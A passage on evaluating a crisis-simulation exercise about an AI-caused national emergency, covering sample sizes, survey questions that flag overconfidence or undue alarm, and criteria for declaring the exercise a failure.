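Before anyone plays, each department should list the changes it already intends to make, so that nobody later credits the exercise with them. Six months after the exercise, someone who doesn't know which departments played should read the current plans and check whether they name a person in charge, set a threshold and include a tested backup. If 10% of departments would improve their plans after reading the briefing and 30% after playing, researchers would need about 62 departments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few countries have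 that many relevant departments, so this part of the evaluation would need to include agencies, local governments or several countries.

### Questions that could reveal harm

A short survey can look for the main ways an exercise might go wrong.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Who can legally close the payment system, and how sure are you, from 0 to 100%? | Players become surer without becoming more accurate |
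| How likely is a national emergency caused by AI in the next five years? | The estimate moves, but players can cite only the script as a reason |
| How much of the harm would a tested backup prevent? | The answer falls because every safeguard failed in the scenario |
| Who should be able to order a shutdown, and who should be able to overrule it? | Players stop wanting any check on the minister |
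| How likely is a national emergency caused by flooding in the next five years? | This rises too, which suggests general alarm |

The first question allows a simple measure of overconfidence. If players are 50% sure on average before the exercise and 45% of them are right, they are overconfident by 5 points. If they leave 80% sure on average and 50% of them are right, they are overconfident by 30 points. In that case the exercise has taught them a little but made them more dangerous in a crisis.

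Organisers should ask players to explain their answer about a shutdown, and compare sessions where the first diagnosis of the attack was right with those where it was wrong. If players' support for unchecked powers depends on which version they played, they learned that view from the script.

### What would count as failure

Organisers should decide what counts as failure before the first session, while they can still be honest about it. Two tests for a single exercise need no statistics. The exercise has failed if, two weeks later, nobody can confirm any of the gaps the players thought they had found. It has also failed if the gaps are real but nobody has taken responsibility for closing one by the six-week meeting.

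The test of a whole programme should be whether playing the exercise teaches people more than reading the briefing. Suppose organisers decide that half a day is worthwhile only if, six weeks later, the share of people who know who does what is at least 10 percentage points higher among players than among readers. With 350 people in each group, the 95% interval would extend about six points either side of the estimate. An estimated advantage of three points would rule out the ten they wanted, and they should send the briefing instead. An estimated advantage of six points would leave the question open rather than show that the exercise had failed, and they would need more sessions.

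Backfire should count as failure even if the other results are good. If the whole interval shows that players have become more overconfident than readers, or have less faith in preparations that work, the organisers should stop and redesign the exercise. A higher estimate of the risk of catastrophe shouldn't count for or against the exercise unless the players can give a reason that would make sense to someone who wasn't in the room.
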